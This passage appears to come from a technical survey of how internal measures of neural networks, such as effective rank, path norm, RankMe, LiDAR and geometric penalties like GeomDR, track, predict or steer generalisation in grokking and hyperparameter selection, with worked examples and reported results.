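The measure could therefore substitute for test loss, but it doesn't give early warning. It is also unclear why neighbouring numbers should be special, since frequency 52 in Nanda and colleagues' network puts 0 and 1 almost on opposite sides of the circle. Halving every embedding halves the measure without changing the arrangement, so some of the measure's fall during training may only reflect shrinking weights.

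### Effective rank at the moment of grokking

Other measures need no knowledge of the mechanism. Effective rank is one of these. The singular values $\sigma_i$ of a matrix say how strongly it stretches its inputs in different directions, and a common version of effective rank is

$$\exp\Big(-\sum_i \bar\sigma_i\log\bar\sigma_i\Big), \qquad \bar\sigma_i = \frac{\sigma_i^2}{\sum_j \sigma_j^2}.$$

Ten equal singular values give an effective rank of 10, and a single dominant one gives a value close to 1. Networks that have grokked tend to have embeddings with low effective rank, which fits the circular algorithm because it needs only a few sines and cosines.

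When a measure is recorded matters a lot. In the single-author preprint *At-Grok Is Not Converged*, Truong (2026) trained small networks on addition and multiplication modulo 59 for 200,000 steps, far beyond the point where test accuracy first passed 90%. The effective rank of the embedding was still falling at that point and took another 17,000 to 18,000 steps to settle, about as long as grokking had taken. Recording it at the moment of grokking would have overstated the final value by a factor of 3 to 5.

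The error can also hide differences between runs. Truong held the weight norm of each network at a chosen multiple of the norm that an unconstrained network reaches when it groks. Effective rank at grokking was about 46 with a multiple of 1.00 and 48 with a multiple of 1.05. After long training, it ended near 42 and 12, respectively. If a lower rank counts as better, the reading at grokking puts the two settings in the wrong order, even though nobody was trying to improve effective rank.

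The setting whose effective rank ended at 42 reached a test accuracy of about 99%, while the one that ended at 12 reached 100%. Even after it has settled, effective rank may reflect how compact a solution is more than how well it works.

On a transformer, the overstatement was smaller, typically 1.3 to 1.5 times. The transformer's results were also erratic, with only 16 of the 21 runs at a fixed weight norm reaching 90% test accuracy. The timing of the compression also depends on the architecture. When Truong added layer normalisation, a standard operation that rescales activations, to an otherwise identical transformer, the share of the compression complete by the time the network grokked fell from 87% to 25%. That comparison used few runs, so the direction of the change is better supported than the exact numbers.

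Training for longer does not guarantee that a measure has reached its final value, even if it has levelled off. In the small network, at one of the weight-decay settings, effective rank levelled off at about 22 after grokking and then fell again, to about 4, while the weight norm roughly doubled.

Truong names no published study that drew a false conclusion from an early reading, and says that the careful earlier work followed the whole course of training. The preprint therefore documents a risk rather than overturning earlier results. It also mentions a concurrent study by Sivasankar in which a measure of Fourier structure settled 500 to 3,000 steps before grokking. One measure can therefore stop changing before accuracy jumps, while most of the change in another is still to come.

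### When generalisation disappears again

Most grokking experiments stop soon after test accuracy rises. In *Grokking and Generalization Collapse*, Prakash and Martin (2025) continued for ten million steps. They trained a network with three layers of weights on 1,000 images of handwritten digits, without weight decay and with initial weights eight times the usual size. Test accuracy peaked after about a million steps and then fell to roughly 50%, while training accuracy remained perfect. They call this decline "anti-grokking".

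Four measures that had tracked the rise in accuracy gave no clear sign of the fall. Activation sparsity, the share of neuron activations below a threshold, kept increasing much as before, and weight norm rose throughout. Local circuit complexity, the change in outputs when 10% of the weights are set to zero, stayed low, although researchers had linked low values to good generalisation. Absolute weight entropy, a measure of how the sizes of the weights are spread, dropped sharply during the collapse, although earlier work had taken a sharp drop as a sign of generalisation.

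Prakash and Martin favour two measures from WeightWatcher, a tool Martin wrote. Both are computed from the weights alone. The first, $\alpha$, describes the eigenvalues of a layer's matrix $W^\top W$, which are the squares of the singular values of *W*. In trained networks, the number of eigenvalues near a large value $\lambda$ often falls off as a power law, $\lambda^{-\alpha}$, so a smaller $\alpha$ means that very large eigenvalues are more common. In their theory, the ideal value is 2 and lower values indicate overfitting. Averaged over two layers, $\alpha$ was about 4.0 before grokking, 2.9 at peak accuracy and 1.1 after the collapse.

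The second measure counts "correlation traps". Prakash and Martin shuffle all the entries of a weight matrix, which destroys any pattern in their arrangement, and compute the eigenvalues again. A trap is an eigenvalue far above the maximum that random matrix theory predicts. It indicates that the weights themselves have an unusual distribution, for instance because a few of them are very large. In the first layer, they found at most one trap at peak accuracy and an average of 7.5 after the collapse.

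These measures detected the collapse, but there is weaker evidence that they would detect one elsewhere. In a control run with a little weight decay, test accuracy dipped slightly and then held steady, yet two traps appeared in the first layer and one in the second. Traps can therefore appear without a collapse, though there were fewer of them than in the run that collapsed.

For the second experiment, Prakash and Martin (2026), in *Late-Stage Generalization Collapse in Grokking*, added a transformer trained on modular addition and again saw generalisation decline after very long training. (According to the abstract, accuracy fell "back to chance" in both networks, but 50% on ten digits is five times the chance level.) Traps were again numerous and became the primary signal. A larger problem is that $\alpha$, now the secondary signal, rose from about 2 instead of falling. Prakash and Martin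 explain that this network had overfitted in every phase, which distorted the power-law fit, and they treat a significant move away from 2 in either direction as a sign of trouble.

That may be right, but a rule taken from the digits experiment, to warn whenever $\alpha$ falls below 2, would have missed the decline on addition. The explanation came after the result, so testing it would require a new prediction on a third task. In the 2025 paper, Prakash and Martin caution that a layer with $\alpha$ near 2 may still generalise poorly. They also suggest a loss term that would pull $\alpha$ towards 2, which would make $\alpha$ a training target.

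### How much warning the measures give

On modular addition, restricted loss began to fall thousands of epochs before test loss. Lin and Wang (2026), in *Mapping the Emergence of Regularization-Driven Dynamics in Grokking*, tested whether it also falls first on another task. Their network receives two numbers from 0 to 47 and decides whether they have the same parity. The correct rule forms a checkerboard over the table of all 2,304 pairs, so they could define restricted loss by keeping only the checkerboard part of the outputs, and excluded loss by removing it.

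They compared the measures on four runs. Restricted loss stayed near chance for almost the entire plateau and began to fall only about 50 epochs before ordinary test loss. Excluded loss fell until around the time of generalisation, then rose. Two measures in the style of Barak and colleagues did no better. The distance of the weights from their starting values levelled off early, and the measure of the checkerboard pattern in the last hidden layer stayed near zero until about the time test loss improved.

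Four runs is a small sample, and Lin and Wang chose them for a clear grokking pattern. Only 105 of the 1,000 runs in the initial pool had a plateau of at least 5,000 epochs, a concentrated rise and a final test accuracy of at least 95%. The selection may have favoured runs whose mechanism forms late and quickly. Even so, these are the cases where an early warning would be most useful, and Lin and Wang knew the exact rule when they built the measures. The long lead on modular addition therefore seems to depend on the task rather than being a general property of restricted loss.

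Lin and Wang did find an earlier signal by intervening in training. They restarted each run from many saved checkpoints, raised or lowered weight decay for 500 epochs, restored it and recorded when the network generalised. Early in the plateau, the timing of generalisation did not vary consistently with the size of the change. Later, larger increases brought generalisation forward more, and larger decreases delayed it more. This pattern was present about 4,000 epochs before the undisturbed run reached 90% test accuracy.

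The experiment has limited use as a forecast, because finding out whether the effects are ordered requires training every restarted copy until it generalises, and by then the undisturbed run will usually have generalised too. It does provide evidence that something changes during the plateau. It also shows that a checkpoint can respond differently to further training than an earlier one did, even when the usual measures, computed from the checkpoint alone, have barely changed.

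### What a reading supports

A progress measure of this kind is evidence of how far one known mechanism has formed in one checkpoint. It is most convincing when deletion experiments have shown that the mechanism produces the outputs, as on modular addition. It cannot show that the network already gives correct answers. At epoch 9,000 of Nanda and colleagues' run, for example, test loss was still flat even though restricted loss had long been falling. Researchers looking for hidden competence in larger models face the same gap between what a network contains and what its outputs show.

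A fall in restricted loss also does not show when a network will generalise. Nanda and colleagues could identify the phases because they had data from the complete run. A partial fall at epoch 5,000 would have been compatible with generalisation soon, much later or, if someone had switched off weight decay, perhaps never, since the networks in their experiments did not grok without some form of regularisation.

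Restricted loss also leaves out most of what the network does, because it is computed after discarding every frequency except the key ones. This is harmless in an ordinary run, since weight decay eventually removes the lookup table as well. But a network could have a perfect circuit at the key frequencies and a large memorised component that overrides it on new sums, and its restricted loss would still be very low. When an experiment optimises an internal measure during training, the training may no longer correct problems in the parts of the network that the measure leaves out.

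## Choosing runs, checkpoints and settings by an internal measure

When a team uses an internal measure just to choose among finished networks, only the order of the values matters. A measure that is a thousand times too large for every network still ranks them correctly.

### Margin, path norm and the score of a ranking

Many comparisons of internal measures include margin and path norm. The margin on a training example is the logit of the correct answer minus the highest logit of any other answer. For example, if a network computing 60 + 50 modulo 97 gives the correct answer, 13, a logit of 9 and its next-highest logit is 5.5, the margin is 3.5. For the whole network, researchers usually take the 10th percentile over the training set, because the minimum would depend on a single example. In theory, a large margin is associated with good generalisation. But multiplying all the logits by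 ten multiplies the margin by ten without changing the network's answers, so many measures combine the margin with the size of the weights.

Path norm is one way to express that size. A path runs from one input of the network through one neuron in each layer to one output. The path norm is

$$\sqrt{\sum_{\text{paths}}\ \prod_{w\,\in\,\text{path}} w^2}.$$

A low path norm is supposed to be a sign of good generalisation. Suppose a tiny network has two paths, one with weights 2 and 3 and the other with weights 1 and 2. The products of the weights are 6 and 2, and the path norm is the square root of the sum of their squares, $\sqrt{36 + 4}$, or about 6.3. A real network has far too many paths to list, but squaring every weight and feeding in an input of all ones gives the same sum. (Some versions also divide the sum by the number of training examples.) Doubling the weights of one layer and halving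 those of the next can change the weight norm, but it leaves the path norm unchanged and, with the common ReLU activation, the network's outputs too.

To score a ranking, researchers often use Kendall's $\tau$ (tau). They go through all pairs of networks and check whether the measure and the true result put each pair in the same order:

$$\tau = \frac{\text{pairs in the same order} - \text{pairs in the opposite order}}{\text{all pairs}}.$$

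Five networks make ten pairs, and if eight of those pairs agree, $\tau$ is 0.6. Random guessing gives about 0. The true result is often the generalisation gap, which is test error minus training error. When every network fits its training data almost perfectly, ranking by the gap is practically the same as ranking by test accuracy.

### What an average correlation hides

Jiang, Neyshabur and colleagues describe their 2019 paper, *Fantastic Generalization Measures and Where to Find Them*, as the first large-scale study of this kind. They varied seven settings, with three values for each, and trained a network with each of the 2,187 combinations on CIFAR-10, a set of small colour photographs in ten classes. Repeats and a second dataset of house numbers brought the total to more than 10,000 networks. They trained every network to about the same training loss so that the training loss alone could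 not predict the gap.

They computed $\tau$ over all the networks and within small groups of networks that differed in only one setting. The table gives the results for four of their measures. A positive value means networks with a lower measure tended to have a smaller gap.

| Measure | All networks | Only depth varies | Only learning rate varies | Only dropout varies |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Path norm | 0.373 | 0.934 | 0.049 | 0.270 |
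| Inverse of the margin | 0.124 | 0.758 | 0.234 | −0.593 |
| Weight norm | 0.073 | 0.330 | 0.174 | −0.516 |
| Number of weights | −0.175 | −0.909 | 0 | 0 |

Path norm ordered about 69% of all pairs of networks correctly. It got about 97% right when the networks differed only in depth but about 52% when they differed only in learning rate, so using it to choose a learning rate would have been little better than chance. When the networks differed only in the amount of dropout (the random switching-off of neurons during training), the one with the larger margin generalised worse in about four out of five pairs, so using margin to choose the amount of dropout would have been worse than chance.

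Jiang and colleagues point out that a measure can have a good overall $\tau$ while capturing the effect of only one setting. A measure that ranked networks perfectly by depth, and at random within each depth, would have an overall $\tau$ of 0.362, nearly as high as path norm's. They therefore also averaged the seven single-setting results. On that average the depth-only measure scores 0.11 and path norm scores 0.311, so path norm does carry some information about the other settings.

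Dziugaite, Drouin and colleagues (2020), in *In Search of Robust Measures of Generalization*, objected that this average can hide failures. If a measure is always right in nine comparisons and always wrong in the tenth, its average error is only 10%, but anyone who relies on it for the tenth will choose the worse network every time. They compared pairs of configurations that differed in one respect, such as three layers against four, with ten random seeds for each, and recorded how often each measure ranked them in the wrong order. Across 1.6 million such rankings, each of the 24 measures had at least one pair of configurations that it ranked wrongly every time.

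Changing the width of these networks barely affected how well they generalised. Only 328 of 4,000 width comparisons showed a difference larger than the noise, so the rest had no right answer. Dziugaite and colleagues discarded them and criticise the earlier study for keeping such cases.

Judging a measure by its worst case is strict, perhaps too strict for a team that only wants to choose a training-set size, where most measures gave the right order. For learning rates, norm-based measures did better than the others. When depth varied, no measure did much better than chance on average on CIFAR-10, although path norm had scored 0.934 on depth with Jiang and colleagues' networks. Dziugaite and colleagues note that the two studies covered different ranges of settings and that most of the earlier networks used dropout, while theirs did not. A measure's record on one collection of networks may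 therefore not carry over to another, even when both contain small image classifiers trained on the same photographs.

By 2021, researchers were already using generalisation measures to steer training. *In Search of Probeable Generalization Measures* (Jaegerman, Damouni and colleagues, 2021) reports that such measures had proven useful for algorithms that tune a network layer by layer, and evaluates which measures would suit that purpose.

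### Equal test error, very different path norm

Zhang and Louis (2025), in *Position*, examined pairs of runs that generalise about equally well. A measure of generalisation should have about the same value for both runs. They call a measure fragile if a small change in training that barely affects test error greatly changes the measure's value or reverses its trend.

Their main example is the path norm of ResNet-50, a 50-layer image network, trained on between 100 and 50,000 pictures of clothing from the FashionMNIST dataset. With stochastic gradient descent (SGD) and a learning rate of 0.01, the path norm was about 100,000 for the smallest training sets and fell fairly steadily as the amount of data grew. Zhang and Louis then replaced SGD with Adam, which adjusts the step size for each weight separately, and changed nothing else. The path norm was now near 0.1 and no longer fell steadily.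 When they lowered Adam's learning rate to 0.001, it started between 100,000 and a million and fell by four orders of magnitude as the data increased. Test error barely changed between the three versions.

Such swings are possible partly because many modern networks contain normalisation layers, which rescale the activations. Multiplying the weights in front of such a layer by ten changes the path norm but not the outputs. Zhang and Louis proved that if a network's outputs do not depend on the overall scale of its weights, training with an exponentially growing learning rate and a matching weight-decay schedule gives exactly the same function at every step as training with fixed values of both. With the growing rate, however, the weights keep getting larger. When Zhang and Louis tried growing learning rates on a small network of this type, the path norm rose by many orders of magnitude while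 test error stayed at about 10%.

The choice of checkpoint can also depend on the optimiser. In a run with SGD, ResNet-50 reached 100% training accuracy at about epoch 27, and its path norm then slowly declined from around 500. With Adam, it reached 100% at about epoch 114, and its path norm rose from about 0.01 to 1 during training, continuing to rise after the network had fitted the training data. Choosing the checkpoint with the lowest path norm would therefore tend to select a late one from the SGD run and an early one from the Adam run.

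Zhang and Louis also made the task harder by corrupting a growing share of the training labels. This raises test error, so a good measure should indicate worse generalisation. With Adam, a tenfold change in learning rate reversed the path norm's trend. With SGD, they saw a similar reversal over a wider range of learning rates. At 0.001, the path norm was between 10,000 and 100,000 and fell as they corrupted more labels, while at 0.1 it was close to zero and rose.

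PAC-Bayes measures, which combine the size of the weights with how much random noise they tolerate, were less sensitive to such changes. But one of the best-regarded of these measures had nearly the same value on handwritten digits, clothing and CIFAR-10 photographs, although test error clearly differed between the three datasets. So a measure can be fairly stable because it is insensitive to most things, including differences in test error that it should reflect.

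To compare fragility across measures, Zhang and Louis took pairs of runs whose test errors differed by at most one percentage point and calculated the typical ratio between their measures. The ratio was about 2.9 for path norm (the median over six combinations of dataset and architecture) but only about 1.2 for the inverse of the margin. The number of weights is the same for all runs of one architecture, so its ratio is exactly 1, but it therefore cannot distinguish those runs. In Jiang and colleagues' experiments, it also correlated with generalisation in the wrong direction when depth varied. Zhang and Louis say that stability is necessary but not sufficient.

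### What a search over settings would select

Suppose a team trains fifty networks, half with SGD and half with Adam at a learning rate of 0.01, and keeps the one with the lowest path norm. If the Adam runs have path norms a million times smaller, the team will keep an Adam run whatever its test error. In the earlier best-of-100 calculation, the measure's error was independent for each network, so the largest errors were spread over good and bad networks alike. Here, runs with the same optimiser share most of their error, so training more networks with each optimiser would not change the outcome.

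Zhang and Louis, for example, trained ResNet-50 on 10,000 ordinary images of handwritten digits, then on images whose pixels they had shuffled with independent random permutations, which leaves a network with almost nothing useful to learn. In these four runs, they kept the checkpoint with the best cross-entropy loss.

| Run | Test error | Path norm |
|---|---|---|
| SGD, ordinary images | 2.2% | 2,980 |
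| Adam, ordinary images | 1.6% | 0.173 |
| SGD, shuffled images | 46.0% | 117 |
| Adam, shuffled images | 43.7% | 0.081 |

The network with the lowest path norm does little better than guessing. With either optimiser, the path norm is lower for the shuffled images than for the ordinary ones. When Zhang and Louis kept the checkpoint with the best accuracy instead, the path norms of the two Adam runs were in the right order (0.022 and 0.084), but those of the SGD runs were still in the wrong order. Few teams would include shuffled images in a search on purpose, though a fault in the data-preparation code could have a similar effect.

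Zhang and Louis agree that a good measure should react to the choice of optimiser, since that choice can affect what a network learns. They criticise only changes in the measure that occur when test error and predictions stay about the same. Restricting a search to one optimiser removes the largest jumps, but learning rate is among the settings that teams most often search over, and changing it alone was enough to reverse the trend.

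Zhang and Louis contrast these measures with a bound that doesn't use the trained weights. It estimates how likely a randomly initialised network with the given architecture is to fit the training labels by chance, using an approximation that treats the network as infinitely wide. The bound ranked the three datasets correctly by difficulty and, for ResNet-50, rose from 0.101 to 0.504 when they shuffled the pixels. It avoids the fragility of path norm, but it depends only on the architecture and the data, so it can't help choose between runs that differ only in learning rate or optimiser.

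### Choosing without labels in self-supervised learning

Self-supervised learning is meant for data without labels, where a team cannot select runs or settings by test accuracy. In its joint-embedding form, a network learns to give similar embeddings to altered versions of the same image, such as versions with different crops or colours. Researchers later reuse the network for other tasks, often by training a linear probe on its activations. The training loss is a poor guide to how well the network will do on these tasks. Researchers usually tune the settings by training a probe on labelled images for every candidate, which is impossible if no labels exist.

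*RankMe* (Garrido, Balestriero and colleagues, 2022) addresses this problem by choosing the setting whose embeddings have the highest effective rank. It puts the embeddings of 25,600 training images into a matrix, one row per image, and calculates the matrix's effective rank with the same exponential formula as in the grokking experiments, but without squaring the singular values.

High rank is a good sign here, whereas low rank was a good sign in grokking, because the two kinds of network typically fail in different ways. A network that has memorised an addition table has more structure in its embeddings than the task requires. A self-supervised network can instead undergo dimensional collapse, in which its embeddings vary in only a few directions and retain too little information for later tasks. A linear probe cannot repair this, because a linear map cannot increase the rank of its input.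 Garrido and colleagues conclude that high rank is necessary for good performance but not sufficient.

They tested the rule on 110 networks from five training methods, mostly pretrained on ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs. On average, networks selected by RankMe had ImageNet accuracy less than half a percentage point below that of networks selected by labels. For the temperature setting of one method, SimCLR, accuracy on the embeddings was 56.5% with RankMe and 56.9% with labels. On ten other datasets, the temperature chosen with RankMe did better, averaging 56.4% against 54.7%, perhaps because choosing by ImageNet labels fits the setting slightly too closely to ImageNet. An earlier label-free measure, α-ReQ, uses the rate at which the eigenvalues decay. Its results were often close to RankMe's, but for the learning rate of another method, VICReg, it led to a network with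 36.2% accuracy when another candidate reached 59.7%.

Garrido and colleagues advise using RankMe only to compare runs of the same method, because methods differ in more than rank. They also found that some full-rank networks were degenerate. When they pretrained on iNaturalist, a dataset of plants and animals, they set a threshold by hand and chose the highest rank they considered realistic. This seems a sensible precaution against an extremal Goodhart effect, but it requires someone to know in advance which values are unrealistically high.

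In *LiDAR*, Thilak, Huang and colleagues (2023) explain how embeddings can have a high rank without useful features. Even a random mapping can have a high effective rank, and a simple linear transformation can give the embeddings almost any spectrum. Self-supervised training methods also include terms or design choices that prevent collapse, often by spreading the embeddings out, so rank is already a target of training to some extent before anyone uses it for selection. In I-JEPA, a method that trains a network to predict the representation of hidden parts of an image, rank rose early in training and then dropped quickly, and the best performance came far from the highest rank.

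LiDAR is their attempt to count only the useful directions. For each of many images, they compute embeddings of several altered versions. Let $\Sigma_b$ be the covariance between the average embeddings of different images, and $\Sigma_w$ the covariance of the altered versions around their own image's average (with a small constant added for stability). They calculate

$$\Sigma_{\text{lidar}} = \Sigma_w^{-1/2}\,\Sigma_b\,\Sigma_w^{-1/2}$$

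and apply the effective-rank formula to its eigenvalues, again without squaring them. Suppose the embeddings have two independent directions. In the first, the variance between images is 4 and the variance within them is 0.5. In the second, the values are 0.1 and 4, so nearly all the variation comes from the random alterations. The total variances are similar, and RankMe is close to 2. The LiDAR eigenvalues are 8 and 0.025, which gives a LiDAR value of about 1.02. The second direction hardly counts.

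Thilak and colleagues compared the measures on I-JEPA in a grid search that varied one setting at a time and in a random search that varied all of them together. The accuracies below are for the networks selected in the grid search.

| Selection by | $\tau$ in grid search | $\tau$ in random search | Accuracy of the chosen network |
|---|---|---|---|
| RankMe | 0.583 | 0.831 | 56.8% |
| RankMe on altered images | 0.751 | 0.899 | 67.9% |
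| LiDAR | 0.816 | 0.843 | 67.9% |
| ImageNet labels | – | – | 70.6% |

Choosing networks by the original RankMe lost less than half a point on the earlier methods but almost 14 points here. LiDAR recovered most of that loss, and so did RankMe when Thilak and colleagues computed it on altered images. In the random search, this version of RankMe ranked the networks better than LiDAR did. Much of the improvement may therefore come from changing the input, and less from LiDAR's more elaborate formula.

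The figures for the last two measures also depend on which part of the model supplies the embeddings. I-JEPA trains a student network alongside a teacher, whose weights are a running average of the student's. The table uses the student's embeddings. When only the size of the hidden image regions varied, LiDAR had a $\tau$ of 0.794 on the student's embeddings and 0.293 on the teacher's. Finding this difference required labels. The point in training at which the measure is taken may also matter, as it did for effective rank in Truong's grokking experiments.

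### How often ordinary searches overfit the validation score

Most searches over settings use labels. A team trains a network with each combination of settings, measures its error on labelled validation data, and keeps the one with the lowest error. This makes validation error a target too, and *Overtuning in Hyperparameter Optimization* (Schneider, Bischl and Feurer, 2025) measures how often selecting by it does harm.

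At each point of a search, the incumbent is the configuration with the lowest validation error so far. Overtuning is the amount by which the current incumbent's test error exceeds that of the best incumbent up to then:

$$\text{overtuning}_t = \text{test}(\lambda^*_t) - \min_{s\le t}\,\text{test}(\lambda^*_s),$$

where $\lambda^*_t$ is the incumbent after *t* configurations. Suppose the default settings have a test error of 20%, a later incumbent 15% and the final one 17%. The overtuning is 2 points. Dividing by the 5 points that the search had gained at its best gives a relative overtuning of 0.4. At a value above 1, the final choice is worse than the default.

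Overtuning means replacing a candidate found earlier in the search with a worse one. It differs from what Schneider and colleagues call meta-overfitting, which is the gap between the winner's validation error and its test error. That gap is expected, because the team selects partly for luck, and it does no harm if the candidates are still in the right order.

Schneider and colleagues reanalysed searches from seven earlier studies covering many learning algorithms and datasets. About 60% of the searches showed no overtuning. Relative overtuning was below 0.1 in about 70% and above 1 in about 10%. These shares exclude the 38.5% of searches in which test performance hardly improved, because dividing by a number close to zero makes the relative value unreliable. Overtuning varied widely between studies. One had almost none, while two had some in over half of their searches and severe cases in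 more than 15%. Schneider and colleagues conclude that the effect is usually mild and deserves most attention when data is scarce.

Selecting by validation score fails fairly often in small ways and occasionally in large ones, even though the score directly estimates what the team wants to know. The score's main source of error is the limited number of examples. For a network with a true error of 10%, a validation set of 1,000 examples gives a standard error of about 0.95 percentage points, and using 4,000 examples halves that. More data or repeated splits can make the ranking more reliable.

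They would not bring the path norms for SGD and Adam closer together, because that difference comes from the formula. The size of such errors depends on which settings the search covers, so RankMe can work almost as well as labels for one training method and lose many points on another. One could calculate overtuning for an internal measure by using that measure instead of validation error to define the incumbent, but this still requires a labelled test set. Thilak and colleagues could see RankMe's 14-point loss on I-JEPA because ImageNet has labels, but a team that chose RankMe because it had no labels would have unknowingly kept the weaker network.

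## Adding a measure of internal geometry to the training loss

Grokking is useful for testing the effect of adding an internal measure to the training loss, because the delay before generalisation is usually so long that a change in it is easy to see. In 2026, several researchers pushed signals that had accompanied generalisation in ordinary runs up or down during training, and recorded when the network generalised.

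### A penalty on surplus dimensions

Kazanskii (2026), in *How to Tame Grokking*, introduced a penalty called GeomDR, for Geometric Dimensionality Regularization. It starts from the activations of one hidden layer on all the training examples. The eigenvalues $\mu_1, \dots, \mu_d$ of their covariance matrix are the variances along *d* perpendicular directions. Effective dimensionality is the square of their sum, divided by the sum of their squares:

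$$\frac{(\mu_1+\mu_2+\dots+\mu_d)^2}{\mu_1^2+\mu_2^2+\dots+\mu_d^2}.$$

Three directions with equal variance give a value of 3. Variances of 8, 1 and 1 give 100/66, or about 1.5, because one direction accounts for most of the variance.

GeomDR does not penalise this quantity itself. It sorts the eigenvalues of each layer from largest to smallest and adds up those beyond a target number $d^*$:

$$L = L_{\text{train}} + \lambda(t)\sum_{\text{layers}}\ \sum_{j>d^*}\mu_j.$$

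With $d^*$ = 2, variances of 8, 1 and 1 give a penalty of 1. If training changes them to 5, 5 and 0, the penalty falls to zero but effective dimensionality rises from 1.5 to 2. Shrinking all the activations tenfold would divide the penalty by 100 and leave effective dimensionality unchanged. In Kazanskii's main network, a normalisation step just before the penalty largely prevents this. In the transformer version, normalisation comes after the penalised activations, so shrinking them can still lower the penalty.

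The penalty is switched off at first so that the network can fit its training data. From step $t_s$, its weight rises smoothly to a maximum:

$$\lambda(t) = \lambda_{\max}\,\frac{1-\cos(\pi q)}{2},$$

where *q* goes from 0 to 1 over the ramp. In the standard set-up for addition, $t_s$ is 2,000, the ramp lasts 333 steps and $\lambda_{\max}$ is 1.

### Generalising fifty times sooner

Kazanskii's main network is a multilayer perceptron (MLP), a stack of layers without a transformer's attention mechanism. It learned addition modulo 97 from 30% of the addition table, and a run counted as generalising once test accuracy had stayed above 99.9% for about 100 steps. Runs without the penalty took about 362,000 steps on average, while runs with GeomDR took about 7,000, which is 52 times fewer.

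The comparison somewhat overstates GeomDR's advantage. One of the five unpenalised runs had not generalised by the limit of 500,000 steps, and Kazanskii counted it as 500,000 in the average. The other four averaged about 328,000. Weight decay was also low in these runs. Raising it tenfold without GeomDR cut the average to about 27,000 steps, so GeomDR was roughly four times faster than the best setting of an ordinary regulariser.

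The effect is still large, and it does not depend on a precise estimate of the eigenvalues. When Kazanskii computed the penalty on a random 5% of the training examples at each step, the runs took about 8,000 steps. With 1%, or 28 examples, they took about 36,000.

### Where the penalty stops helping

Kazanskii varied the target $d^*$ and the starting step separately, with ten runs for each value. The table gives the average and standard deviation of the number of steps to generalisation, in thousands. Runs that never generalised count as 500.

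| Setting | Addition | Division |
|---|---|---|
| $d^*$ = 2 | 17.0 ± 16.3 | 81.1 ± 154.3 |
| $d^*$ = 8 | 15.2 ± 24.3 | 64.8 ± 110.8 |
| $d^*$ = 16 | 7.0 ± 1.5 | 37.1 ± 41.0 |
| $d^*$ = 48 | 14.5 ± 18.1 | 61.9 ± 154.1 |
| $d^*$ = 64 | 7.0 ± 1.3 | 60.9 ± 154.5 |
| Start at step 500 | 21.9 ± 29.6 | 15.3 ± 6.5 |
| Start at step 2,000 | 7.0 ± 1.5 | 61.9 ± 154.1 |
| Start at step 16,000 | 25.5 ± 17.2 | 24.5 ± 8.8 |

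On addition, restricting the activations to eight or fewer directions made generalisation slower and more erratic. The standard deviation was larger than the mean, which suggests that a few runs were very slow. Kazanskii describes targets from 16 to 64 as consistently good, although the runs at 48 were about as erratic as those at 8. Starting the penalty very early also hurt on addition, perhaps because it disrupted useful structure before it had formed. An early start did no such harm on division, where all ten runs with the penalty starting at step 500 generalised fairly quickly, while one of the ten with it starting at step 2,000 never generalised.

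Very weak penalties had little effect, and overly strong ones could destabilise training or prevent grokking. The right strength depends on the task. For composing permutations, the best schedule used $\lambda_{\max}$ = 33.3 and reduced the average from about 300,000 steps to 12,800. With $\lambda_{\max}$ = 1, the value that worked for addition, the averages were between about 149,000 and 274,000 steps.

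The most worrying failure appeared when the network was made wider. On a transformer of width 32, a tuned penalty roughly halved the time to generalisation on addition. When Kazanskii kept the same settings and doubled the width to 64, only two of five penalised runs generalised within 200,000 steps, and at width 128 only one did. All five unpenalised runs generalised at both widths. The target of four directions suited the small transformer but was apparently too restrictive for the larger ones.

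Like most grokking researchers, Kazanskii used no separate validation set, so the test labels used to choose settings were also used to measure their success. Every run also used the same split between training and test examples. This reuse matters little for the main result on addition, because the gap is wide and seven of the ten later runs used random seeds that played no part in choosing the schedule. It matters more for finer choices, such as using $d^*$ = 16 rather than 32.

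The measure was also a poor guide to when an unpenalised network would generalise. Effective dimensionality in the deepest hidden layer had halved by 15,000 to 25,000 steps, but generalisation came only at 250,000 to 500,000. Kazanskii is right that the halving always came first, but stopping training then would have left a network that had memorised its training data. With GeomDR, the gap between halving and generalisation shrank to two or three thousand steps. However, the penalty directly caused part of the fall in dimensionality, so the smaller gap is weak evidence that one led to the other.

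The penalty helped, but effective dimensionality became less informative about generalisation once the penalty controlled it. This is a mild Goodhart effect. Networks with a larger target $d^*$ kept a higher effective dimensionality in the deepest layer, but those with targets of 16 and 64 took practically the same time to generalise. The dimensionality measured in these networks mostly reflects the target that the researcher chose.

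### Boosting and suppressing an early-warning signal

GeomDR only pushes dimensionality down. Xu (2026), in *Early-Warning Signals of Grokking via Loss-Landscape Geometry*, pushed a different signal in both directions. The signal, called the commutator defect, measures how much the order of two training steps matters. Starting from the same weights, one takes a step on a small batch *A* and then on a batch *B*, and repeats this in the opposite order. With step size $\eta$ and starting gradients $g_A$ and $g_B$, the defect is

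$$\mathcal{D} = \frac{\lVert\theta_{AB}-\theta_{BA}\rVert}{\lVert\eta g_A\rVert\,\lVert\eta g_B\rVert}.$$

In an example with a single weight, the weight starts at 1, the step size is 0.1, the gradient on *A* equals the weight, and the gradient on *B* is always 1. A step on *A* followed by a step on *B* moves the weight from 1 to 0.9 to 0.8, while the reverse order moves it from 1 to 0.9 to 0.81. Dividing the difference of 0.01 by the squared step size, also 0.01, gives a defect of 1. If neither gradient changed with the weight, the order would make no difference and the defect would be zero.

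Xu studied two tasks besides modular arithmetic. In SCAN, a network translates commands such as "jump twice" into sequences of actions. In the Dyck task, a network trained on only 50 strings of brackets predicts how deeply nested each position in a string is. The defect rose before generalisation in 11 of the 12 SCAN runs that generalised and in 14 of the 15 Dyck runs. At the slowest learning rates, it rose within the first 3% to 5% of the steps leading up to generalisation.

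To test whether the signal matters, Xu first trained ordinary networks and identified the few directions in which their weights had mostly moved. Xu then restarted training from the same initial weights with one of four interventions. Two increased the defect, one with a single kick to the weights and the other with repeated noise. The other two suppressed movement outside the main directions, either by deleting that part of the gradient or by penalising it.

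| Intervention | Modular arithmetic | SCAN | Dyck |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | Generalises | 9,500 to 17,500 steps | About 2,900 steps |
| Single kick | No effect | Does not generalise | About 1,500 steps |
| Repeated noise | No effect | About 8,500 steps | About 40% faster |
| Deleting part of the gradient | Does not generalise | About 28,500 steps | About 4,500 steps |
| Penalising that part | Does not generalise | Does not generalise | Delayed |

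Suppression delayed or prevented generalisation on all three tasks. Boosting had no effect on modular arithmetic and helped on Dyck. On SCAN, mild noise helped, but the kick stopped the network from generalising within its training budget. Xu reports that noise on SCAN gave a 32% gain over the fastest ordinary run, but 8,500 steps against 9,500 is a gain of about 11%, which is small compared with the spread between ordinary runs.

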